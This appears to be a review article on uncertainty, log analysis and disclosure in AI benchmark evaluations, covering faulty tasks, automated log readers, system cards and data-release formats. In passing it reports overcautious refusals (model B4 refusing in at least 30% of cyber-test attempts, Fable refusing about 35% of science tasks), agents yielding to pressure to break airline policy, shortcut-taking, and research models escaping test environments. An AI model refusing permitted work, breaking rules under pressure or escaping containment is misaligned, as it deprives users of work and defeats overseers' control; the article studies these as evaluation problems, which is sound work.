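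Missing tools can lower scores too. Researchers at Transluce, which makes the log-reading software Docent, improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the standard setup lacked. Epoch AI found that better scaffolds raised scores on SWE-bench by as much as 20%.

Refusals are another source of false failures. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 logs from its private cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. One model, anonymised as B4, refused in at least 30% of its attempts, and the grader counted every refusal as a failure. The logs of those attempts ran to about 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".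 B4 usually entered the apology in the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

How much B4's refusals lowered its score depends on how they were spread across tasks. The institute's main measure is pass@10, which requires only one success in ten tries. If B4 had refused at random, it would still have made about seven real attempts at a typical task, and its score would have changed little. If it always refused the same tasks, the test did not measure its ability on them. Judging from the logs, B4 seems to have refused some tasks more than others. In a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, it ran almost no commands on seven. The institute concluded that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate without the refusals, but could not say how much higher without rerunning the tests.

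Three other models often stopped using their tools and wrote long messages that declared the task impossible or gave the user instructions. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to "high". These problems may also have lowered scores, and better prompts might fix some of them.

### More runs repeat the error

Errors like these affect every run in the same way, so repetition only narrows the interval around the wrong value, as Table A shows. Suppose the answer key for item 8 is wrong and the model actually solves that item every time. Its benchmark accuracy is then 70%, but the recorded average is 60%. The 95% intervals for benchmark accuracy, calculated from Table A's within-item variance, would be:

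| Runs | 95% interval around 60% | Contains the true 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% to 76% | Yes |
| 4 | 52% to 68% | No |
| 16 | 56% to 64% | No |

If $b$ is the systematic error, the average squared distance between the score and the true benchmark accuracy is $b^2$ plus the within-item variance divided by the number of attempts:

$$b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{NR}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. If $b$ is 10 points, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 12.9 points with one run and 10.8 with four, and no number of runs can bring it below 10. An evaluator who read a single log of item 8 and saw that the answer was right could remove all 10 points.

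Adding new items from the same source doesn't necessarily reduce bias either. If the designers make the same kind of mistake in one item out of ten, a benchmark ten times as long will have about the same bias but a much narrower confidence interval.

### Half the tasks in an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate log analysis on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In each task, an agent chats with a customer played by another language model, looks up bookings in a database, and changes them as a written policy allows. The study used pass^5 results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a simple scaffold without the leaked examples.

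The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They used these tasks to write a rubric for labelling logs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the policy and the answer key, then used the rubric to label each failure as the agent's fault or the benchmark's. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

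Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent could pass these tasks only by breaking the rules it had been given. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a birth date in the answer key that didn't match the customer's record.

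Without the faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the two halves of the benchmark are the same size, the average on the faulty half must have been 1.6%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability, which goes slightly too far. They removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, so nobody knows whether agents would pass 40% of the repaired versions. The search also concentrated on failures, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. It is safer to conclude that the original score gave almost no information about half of the tasks.

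Removing tasks also increases the sampling error. For a model that scores 40% on the 25 sound tasks, the 95% interval for generalized accuracy extends nearly 20 points in either direction.

Reading the logs also showed that agents with similar scores can fail in different ways. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. A language model searched the logs of these tasks for cases where the agent gave in and granted a refund, credit or upgrade that it should have refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline would care about that difference, although 13 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

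Some failures are also much more expensive than others. In the HAL logs for the same benchmark, one agent refunded a customer $200 instead of $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000. Both attempts scored zero, as a refusal to help would have. The examples come from the official agent that Kapoor and colleagues later discarded, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

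### Searching thousands of logs

Few evaluators can read thousands of logs themselves, so most use a language model to search them. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for doing this well:

1. **Decide what the analysis is for.** To catch a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, evaluators can check every flagged log by hand, so the priority is to miss nothing. To measure how a behaviour relates to success, they have to limit both false alarms and misses.
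2. **Check that the logs are complete enough.** Nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without seeing all the instructions it received.
3. **Write a rubric and test it against human readers.** Evaluators start with a broad question, read some logs, and narrow it to specific conditions. They then compare the model's labels with human labels, preferably on logs that they didn't use to write the rubric.
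4. **Compare the labels with the results.** A shortcut that appears only in failed attempts can't have inflated the score. Claims about causes require an experiment.

HAL's log search illustrates why the last principle matters. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 label logs for six kinds of behaviour, including tool errors, checking one's own work, and obstacles in the test environment such as a crashed browser. Obstacles were much more common in failed attempts:

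| Benchmark | Failed attempts with an obstacle | Successful attempts with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 40% | 11% |

The AssistantBench row shows the most striking gap, largely because that benchmark's rubric flagged an obstacle only if the agent never gave a final answer, and such an attempt can hardly succeed. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, many agents met an obstacle and still succeeded.

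In the version of the paper published in 2026, Kapoor and colleagues added a regression that adjusts for the model, the benchmark and the task. The odds of success were 45% lower when an agent met an obstacle and 87% higher when it checked its own work. They label these results "causal inference", which is too strong, because an agent may check its work only when the attempt is already going well. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the logs can't establish whether an agent would have passed without a given problem. To find out, they would have to remove the problem and restart the attempt from where it occurred, which was beyond their budget.

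Nadgir and colleagues searched CORE-Bench logs for attempts wrongly marked as failures or as passes. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 to check failed attempts for signs that the agent had in fact solved the task, and passes for signs that it had not really reproduced the result. They also used the models to check whether the answer was already available in a file in any attempt. People then read every flagged log and the logs of all failed tasks.

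They also sorted 56 failures on the corrected benchmark by cause. Agents in HAL's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, accounted for 26, including 14 in which the agent computed the wrong quantity. Agents in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, accounted for 20, almost all because the agent timed out, could not install software, or gave up. Longer time limits and better installation tools might help agents in OpenCode, but would do little to stop an agent from computing the wrong quantity.

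### How reliable the automated readers are

Kirgis and colleagues compared the models' labels on the airline tasks with their own labels. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that the human reviewers agreed were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the reader flagged. The last row shows a separate review by researchers at Amazon.

| Reader | Tasks flagged, of 50 | Precision | Recall |
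|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models found nearly all the faults but also flagged many sound tasks. If the researchers had accepted GPT-5's labels without checking, they would have thrown out 35 of the 50 tasks. The high recall may be inflated, because the researchers saw the models' flags before deciding for themselves.

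Human judgement is also fallible. The two groups of researchers disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks. Sonnet flagged all 24 tasks that the Amazon group had faulted, including four that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, so some of its apparent false alarms may be real faults.

Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for human checks. GPT-5 and Sonnet both flagged at least six tasks that the human reviewers considered sound. Kapoor and colleagues report close agreement between GPT-5 and another Claude model on one HAL rubric, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Their human checks were more informative, confirming between 87% and 100% of the flags in three samples of 31 to 49 logs. The 100% result came from 31 logs, so its Wilson interval extends down to 89%. None of the samples tested the rubrics for shortcuts or obstacles, and none measured how many cases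 GPT-5 had missed.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Half of the airline tasks were faulty, so even a random flag would be right half the time. Sonnet flagged 9 of the 25 sound tasks, or 36%. If it made errors at the same rates on a benchmark with faults in only 5% of tasks, about seven out of eight flags would be false. People would have to check each flagged task before removing it.

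Reviewers who read only a sample of logs can miss rare cheating. If agents cheat in 3% of attempts, a reviewer who reads 100 random logs still has about a 5% chance of seeing no cheating ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). The UK AI Security Institute recommends choosing logs by a sampling procedure that allows this kind of calculation. It had not done this in its own review, where it had only spot-checked its automated labels.

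Even a careful review can miss faults that only certain agents expose. Nadgir and colleagues built a companion to CORE-Bench with tasks from other scientific fields, and cut it to 24 tasks after reading one set of logs. They then found enough errors in logs from 12 more agents to remove another five tasks. They plan to keep correcting both benchmarks as new problems appear.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis. One is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. CORE-Bench is strong evidence against relying on that, because its designers had checked every paper by hand and the errors emerged only when agents became good enough to expose them. Another is that only results matter, so a shortcut should count as a success. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may not exist there, as when an agent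 that passed by finding a published answer is given a company's unsolved problem.

The last objection is that automated readers are expensive and make mistakes, so the money might be better spent on more runs or tasks. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £300 to run ten checks on 90 long logs, querying GPT-4.1 separately for every message. At that rate, checking all 6,390 logs would have cost about £21,000, although most successful attempts are shorter. Checking whole logs at once is much cheaper. The HAL evaluations used about 2.5 billion tokens, and reading them all once at GPT-5's price at the time would have cost roughly $3,100, compared with the $40,000 spent producing them. But the institute found that its checks were less reliable when the model read a whole log at once.

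Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing additional runs. That was clearly true for CORE-Bench, where more runs would not have corrected the 17-point error. It isn't true when two agents have similar scores on a sound benchmark, because the logs of one run can't show how often the ranking would change across runs. Since most of HAL's evaluations were single runs, its logs can show why an agent failed a task, but usually not how often it would fail that task if run again.

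## Surveys of what papers, laboratories and guidelines report

Outsiders can recompute an interval or reread a failed attempt only if the evaluator has published enough detail. Most papers don't even state any uncertainty. Surveys have found that between 16% and 46% do, depending on which papers the researchers counted.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

The lower figure comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. They screened these with a small model, GPT-4o mini, which left 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

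Of the 445 papers, 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Any kind of estimate qualified, so this count is generous. The review's worked example presents the GSM8K paper's standard deviations over several runs as good practice, although they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The coding was not reliable enough to justify a decimal place. One expert read each paper, and a second independently read a random 46 of them. Their agreement across 30 questions averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect. For a yes/no question, 0.524 means agreeing on 76% of papers. That would be poor for a practice found in only 16% of papers, because two readers who each ticked 16% at random would agree on 73%. Agreement was probably better than average on the question about statistics, since an error bar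 is easier to recognise than a contested definition, but the figure should still be no more precise than "about one in six".

Bean and colleagues also recorded how benchmark makers chose their items. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. At least 27% took some of their items from whatever data was at hand. For most benchmarks, then, a confidence interval for generalized accuracy describes a hypothetical population from which the items were not randomly sampled.

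The review ends in 2024, the year Miller's paper on error bars appeared, so it can't show whether the paper's advice had any effect. It covers only papers that introduced benchmarks, which leaves out the many later papers that report scores on them. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Papers that compare systems with AI judges

The higher figure comes from a different population. *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes an audit of preprints from 2024 to 2026 in which an AI model judges the output of other systems. Five search queries, fixed before any papers were read, returned 628 papers. The audit drew 320 of these at random and successfully coded 312, of which 227 used an AI judge to compare systems. Among the papers where the question applied, about 46% reported uncertainty and about 20% reported any replication.

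A language model coded the papers. For each answer, it had to quote the supporting passage or record that the paper did not state it, and human checks agreed with it about 88% of the time. The researchers had discarded two simpler programs that searched for key phrases, because these couldn't distinguish repeated training runs from repeated evaluation runs. Training a model five times and testing each version once measures something different from testing a single model five times.

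One of the two surveys covers papers that introduce benchmarks, and the other covers papers that compare systems, where a statistical test is more obviously needed. The surveys also cover overlapping years and their percentages have different denominators, so the figures of 16% and 46% should not be read as a rise.

The second audit also found 60 claimed improvements in score, but only 39 of the papers stated how many items they used. To estimate a rough standard error for the other 21, a reader has to look up the size of the benchmark and assume that the researchers ran all of it.

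### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, asked whether a reader could work out what an evaluator had run. They had found two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, and after an afternoon of reading they still couldn't decide which score to cite. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the maintainers had meanwhile changed which scaffold version they labelled official.

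The survey covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question-and-answer benchmarks, which it calls static. Each paper received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of up to five fields.

| Field | What full marks require | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Tools, stopping rule, exact software image | 0.44 | not applicable |
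| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Counts of each kind of failure, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none gave a fixed identifier for the software environment. Several identified a Docker image (a packaged copy of the environment) by a label that its owner can later move to a different image. Someone who follows the same instructions a year later may therefore run different software without knowing it.

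Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in any of the papers, and every zero was for an omission. They conclude that evaluation software should record these details automatically after each run, and they provide patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agents do so.

The averages are fragile because a single auditor scored each paper once, and not always consistently. The paper that introduced MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for cost because it reported training compute, but the original SWE-bench paper also reported training compute and got zero. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59. Removing the scaffold field, which applies only to agents, lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although the authors suggest that this field pulls the average down. After these adjustments, the agent papers among these twelve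 still disclose less than the static ones. For two of the agent papers, the auditor worked from the abstract and the code repository instead of the full text.

The audit has no field for error bars, and it doesn't require item-level results or logs. AgentBench, the highest-scoring agent paper, received full marks for inference settings while reporting a single pass over each task. A paper could score 1.0 overall without indicating how much its results would vary.

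### What laboratories publish at a launch

Most public scores come from AI companies' launch posts and system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's recent documents provide more than a bare average. The website Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are averages over five trials unless otherwise noted. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

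On SWE-bench Verified, the website Agentpedia lists five-trial averages of 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5, compared with 88.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. If the intraclass correlation is 0.74, the median in Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, the standard error for generalized accuracy is about 0.9 points for Fable 5 and 1.3 for Opus 4.8. Fable's lead over Opus is then about four times the standard error of the gap, even without pairing. The half-point gap between Fable and Mythos could be due to chance, even if the comparison is limited to these 500 tasks.

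Comparisons between companies are weaker. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic took competitors' scores from the competitors' own documents and did not rerun their models. A table compiled this way mixes scaffolds, time limits and numbers of attempts.

Claude Mythos Preview averaged 82% on the 89 tasks of *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, and OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4 with its own specialised scaffold. The 7-point gap is barely larger than the 6 points Anthropic's engineers gained on the same benchmark by changing only the computing resources.

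The notes give the sample as 89 tasks with five attempts each, or 445 trials. This detail is useful, but readers may wrongly treat the 445 trials as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. With a correlation of 0.74 between attempts at the same task, the correct standard error for generalized accuracy is 3.6 points.

An average may also include another model's work. Fable 5's safeguards can hand a task to a different Claude model partway through, and Agentpedia reports that this happened in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%. Outside testers had the same problem on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks because it flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and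 switched to Opus 4.8. The system recorded the switch as a separate event in the log, not in the response, so a tester who saved only the responses would have credited Fable with Opus's answers. The testers reported Fable's results both on the tasks it had completed alone and on the mixed ones.

Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, according to the document's change log. The corrections change the effort setting at which Fable did best on one benchmark and replace "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. These mistakes are small, but a reader who has only the figures is unlikely to notice them.

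The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a caution that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. After 100 flawless results, the Wilson interval still allows a failure rate of up to 3.7% on tests of the same kind, and the rate could be higher in other settings.

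Launch posts also report achievements that aren't averages. Anthropic's post on the 5.2 models says the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, so we don't need an error bar to know that it succeeded. But a success like this shows only that at least one attempt worked, and readers need the number of attempts to judge how often it would work again. OpenAI quotes a customer who found GPT-6 Astra state-of-the-art on the customer's internal coding benchmarks, which outsiders cannot inspect.

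Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps, but they often depend on the developer too. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on strong performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. A bootstrap over items can't express the uncertainty in a judgement that rests on one main task. METR states at the top of its summary that Anthropic was able to review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version.

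### Error bars without labels

Companies that publish error bars often don't make clear what the bars show. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looked at recent charts and tables and found that nearly all the bars showed one standard error, which is about half the length of a 95% interval. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus standard errors. Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, printed a plus-or-minus figure that its full leaderboard called only a "range". Epoch AI, a research organisation, labelled its bars as standard errors in two views of its interactive chart but not in the others. METR's time-horizon chart was the only one Arawjo came across that used 95% intervals, and it labelled them clearly, though the bars were almost too faint to see. The examples were gathered informally from one researcher's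 social media feed, so they can't be used to estimate how common these practices are.

Anthropic labelled some of its bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". This is more informative than no label because it gives a method and a resampled unit. Taken literally, it means Anthropic kept the problems fixed and redrew the attempts at each one, which measures benchmark accuracy. But readers can't tell from the label whether the bar is a standard error or a confidence interval, or what the confidence level is. Arawjo also wonders whether Anthropic meant a clustered standard error, which would treat the problems as a sample and describe generalized accuracy.

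The difference can be large. Take a model that averages 95% on 500 problems over five runs, again with a correlation of 0.74:

| Possible meaning of the bar | Length on each side (points) |
|---|---|
| One standard error, attempts vary | 0.2 |
| 95% interval, attempts vary | 0.4 |
| One standard error, problems vary | 0.9 |
| 95% interval, problems vary | 1.7 |

A second model at 96% would look clearly better under the first reading but indistinguishable under the last. The label also omits the number of attempts per problem. Bootstrapping within problems makes the bar about 11% too short with five attempts and about 29% too short with two.

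A reader can sometimes infer from the length of an error bar whether it shows a 95% interval or a standard error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 65.5% ± 6.2% on the company's software engineering benchmark, and Opus 4.8 a score of 45.3% ± 6.3%. With one attempt per task, 6.2 points would be a 95% interval if the benchmark had about 226 independent tasks, or a standard error if it had about 59, so a reader who knows the number of tasks can make a good guess. Fable 5's 20-point lead is significant either way. Unpaired gaps between about 9 and 17 points would be significant only if the figures are 95% intervals. The three models below Opus 4.8 are all within 5 points of it, too close to separate on either reading.

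Even a correctly labelled standard error can be misread. The software company Vellum reproduces Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Vellum writes that the doubling "survives any reasonable error bar". The results support an improvement, since the gap is more than four times its standard error, but they don't establish that the score doubled. If the two scores are independent and each has a standard error of 4 points, the 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 1.5 to 3.0. In the same table, Opus 5 at 29.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4% are too close to rank without item-level results.

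The Terminal-Bench-Science results can also be checked against an outside source, which is rare. The public leaderboard lists Opus 5 at 30.0%, based on three trials per task with the Claude Code scaffold, which differs by one point from Anthropic's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, but with standard errors of about 4 points, a much larger difference could have arisen by chance.

Arawjo recommends 95% intervals with a label on every chart, and suggests replacing error bars with bands that fade out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits. The fading discourages readers from treating the end of a bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. The label still has to name the resampled unit, because the fading would not show which kind of accuracy the band describes.

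### Leaderboards that release the data

A missing label on an error bar does much less harm when the underlying results are public. METR, Terminal-Bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard all release theirs, so readers can compute the interval they need. Readers cannot do this when a leaderboard publishes only an average and a "range".

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that any leaderboard could, on its own, start accepting a small file with each score that lists the benchmark version, scaffold, settings, cost and failure counts. The leaderboard would show next to the score which of these the submitter had disclosed. It could also group submissions that used the same scaffold, so that readers compare similar submissions. The file would be more useful if it also included the score of each attempt, which for 500 tasks and five runs is only 2,500 ones and zeros.

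### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance on these questions is voluntary. In the United States, NIST announced the first public draft of a guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary, and asked commenters which practices evaluators already follow and which are still emerging.

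European rules have more force. The EU's AI Act legally obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can sign and follow a voluntary code of practice, or show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility is hard to demonstrate without repeated runs or detailed records, but a company can demonstrate it to a regulator without publishing anything.

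The most specific advice is in a July 2026 document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network's members are nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and the European Union. The document addresses independent evaluators and builds on NIST AI 800-2, which it still cites as the initial public draft. It has no legal force. On the main questions, it gives this advice:

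- **Runs.** Evaluators should make several attempts at each item, both to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much results vary, and should document the number they chose. They should also calculate beforehand how many items they need.
- **Uncertainty.** They should report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals.
- **Records.** They should keep full logs of the tested model and of any AI judge, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings.

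The advice on uncertainty would not have prevented the problems Arawjo describes. Evaluators can follow it by reporting either a bar of one standard error or a 95% interval, which is nearly twice as long. The document doesn't advise evaluators to state whether they are measuring benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, which NIST's own statistical report of February 2026 treats as the first thing to settle.

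The document is stricter about tuning, and calls adjusting prompts on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and only 20% to 30% for the reported result, which would be 100 to 150 items on a benchmark of 500. This split removes the winner's curse but roughly doubles the width of the confidence interval on a fixed benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls these shares a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with a large benchmark can reserve a much larger share for the final score.

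In its guidance on logs, the document says that averages are useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own, and that poorly organised runs can lead to conclusions that third parties cannot verify. It asks evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and to read transcripts, especially those of failures and odd results. It tells them to keep the logs but does not ask them to publish them.

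## Arguments for withholding questions and logs, and partial forms of release

Evaluators who withhold questions or logs give four main reasons: published questions get into training data, logs of dangerous-capability tests could help someone cause harm, logs can contain personal data or trade secrets, and preparing a release takes work. These are often good reasons to keep full transcripts private, but much weaker reasons to withhold item-level scores, because a grid of ones and zeros contains none of the text.

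### Questions that leak into training data

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions can score well by remembering the answers, a problem called contamination. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of the ten recent ones. Chance can't explain that split, although the recent problems may also have been harder. Keeping questions off the internet doesn't fully protect them, because an evaluator testing a commercial model has to send it every question, and the provider may log them.

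Truong and colleagues therefore want benchmark makers to keep the content secret but publish the design, meaning what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publisher keeps the current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They acknowledge that private benchmarks create conflicts of interest, such as when a company ranks models and also sells services to their developers.

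Their definition of secret content includes the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and keeping that rule secret is harder to defend. If CORE-Bench Hard's grading rule and results had been secret, no outsider could have noticed that its grader was rejecting correct answers.

The OpenEval researchers reply in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent and detect. Developers can filter test questions out of their training data only if they know the questions, and outsiders need the models' answers to investigate a suspicious score. Filtering works when developers are careful, but it does not stop one from training on the test deliberately. The researchers accept that some benchmarks will need hidden questions, access for verified users only, or a delay before release.

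Contamination is a weak reason to withhold per-question scores. The remaining risk is that a developer who has logged the questions and its model's answers could use a published pass to confirm that an answer was right. Giving the items random labels and shuffling their order largely prevents this, since the developer can't tell which score belongs to which question.

### Misuse, personal data and trade secrets

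Outside access can expose a company's trade secrets, weaken its safeguards against misuse and reveal sensitive data about individuals, according to *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a 2024 report from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Publishing run logs can create all three risks. The log of a successful hacking test contains a working attack, and logs from an agent tested on a company's own support cases may contain customers' details. A log may also include the model's reasoning, which a rival could use as training data.

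Secrecy is a problem here too, because outsiders most need to check the most dangerous capabilities. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses recent incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Auditors therefore have no agreed standard to apply, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop one from judgements whose basis is secret.

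These replies make a strong case for publishing results and methods, but readers can learn that a model succeeded in seven of ten attempts without seeing a working attack. The UK AI Security Institute's review of its private cybersecurity tests is a good compromise, because it reported how often models refused or gave up while anonymising the models and keeping the tasks secret.

Item scores can reveal sensitive information if the labels describe the tasks, because readers could see which model is best at a particular kind of attack. Neutral labels remove most of that risk. Publishing only the scores also protects personal data and model reasoning, since a table of scores contains neither.

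### The work of preparing a release

The OpenEval researchers concede that releases take effort, but they note that evaluators already have the responses and don't need to rerun the models. Evaluators still have to convert, check and upload the files. A short script can do most of this for scores. Logs take much more work, because someone has to look for passwords, personal data and licensed text in what may be millions of words.

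If evaluators don't release their results, other researchers have to pay to reproduce them. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent once through seven of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. The most expensive single run, on GAIA, cost $2,829.

### Every Eval Ever and the two MMLU scores

A shared file format reduces the work further. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, introduce one, along with a public database that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record describes one evaluation run and has four main parts:

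- who ran the evaluation, and whether they also developed the model
- which model they tested, and through which provider or software
- the settings, such as temperature and maximum answer length
- the scores, what they measure, and any standard error or confidence interval

An optional second file has a row for each item, with the question, the model's answer or full transcript, and the score. Converters produce both files from the output of three widely used evaluation harnesses, the programs that send questions to a model and score its answers.

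Two published MMLU scores for the same model, LLaMA 65B, show why settings need to be recorded. The model scored 63.7% with the HELM harness and 48.8% with lm-eval-harness. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error would be only about 0.4 points, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain the 15-point gap. Batzner and colleagues attribute it to the harnesses. Their database keeps both scores as valid records and names the harness in each. If someone submits a score without naming the harness, the software gives a warning and marks the field as missing, so that later users can exclude the record.

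Differences in settings also affect recent comparisons. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* reports that OpenAI, starting with o3-mini, used only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Google appears to have used all of them for Gemini 3. It also reports that OpenAI averaged o3-mini's score over four trials and Google averaged Gemini 3's over ten. A model that scores 80% on the 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23. With item-level scores, a reader could compare both models on the 477 tasks they share.

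Batzner and colleagues also reran three older models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each item's score with the official one. On a test of matching product listings, both runs had 1,000 items with the same identifiers, but none of the questions matched. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed selected different products. Anyone who paired the results by identifier would have compared answers to unrelated questions. On a reasoning test, one model had officially scored zero on every item because its recorded answers were blank. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the software treated as the end of the answer. A reader with only the scores could not have identified this cause.

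A format can't supply details that the original evaluators never recorded. Averaged across the 31 kinds of source in the database, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model. About 71% of records come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers often give only an average. The item-level file also requires the question, which is awkward for evaluators who want to release scores without text.

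### What each kind of partial release allows

| Release | What outsiders can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Average and variance components | Both kinds of interval for one model, if items are independent | Gaps between models, faulty items |
| Item scores with anonymous labels | Paired intervals, pass^k, items with suspicious patterns | Why an attempt failed, whether the answer key is right |
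| Logs released after a delay | Grading errors, shortcuts and refusals | Anything in the logs before the release date |
| Logs shown to approved reviewers | The reviewers' published conclusions | The evidence behind them |
| Private test run by a third party | Whatever results the third party publishes | The questions and answer key |

The smallest useful addition to an average is the two variance components, which Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting with every score. A reader who has these and the numbers of items and runs can calculate both kinds of interval.

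Variance components alone aren't enough to compare two models. Suppose two models each have the components in Table A, from four runs on the same ten items. The standard error of the gap is about 8.5 points if the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across items, but 20.5 points if the rates are unrelated. Readers need the item scores to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

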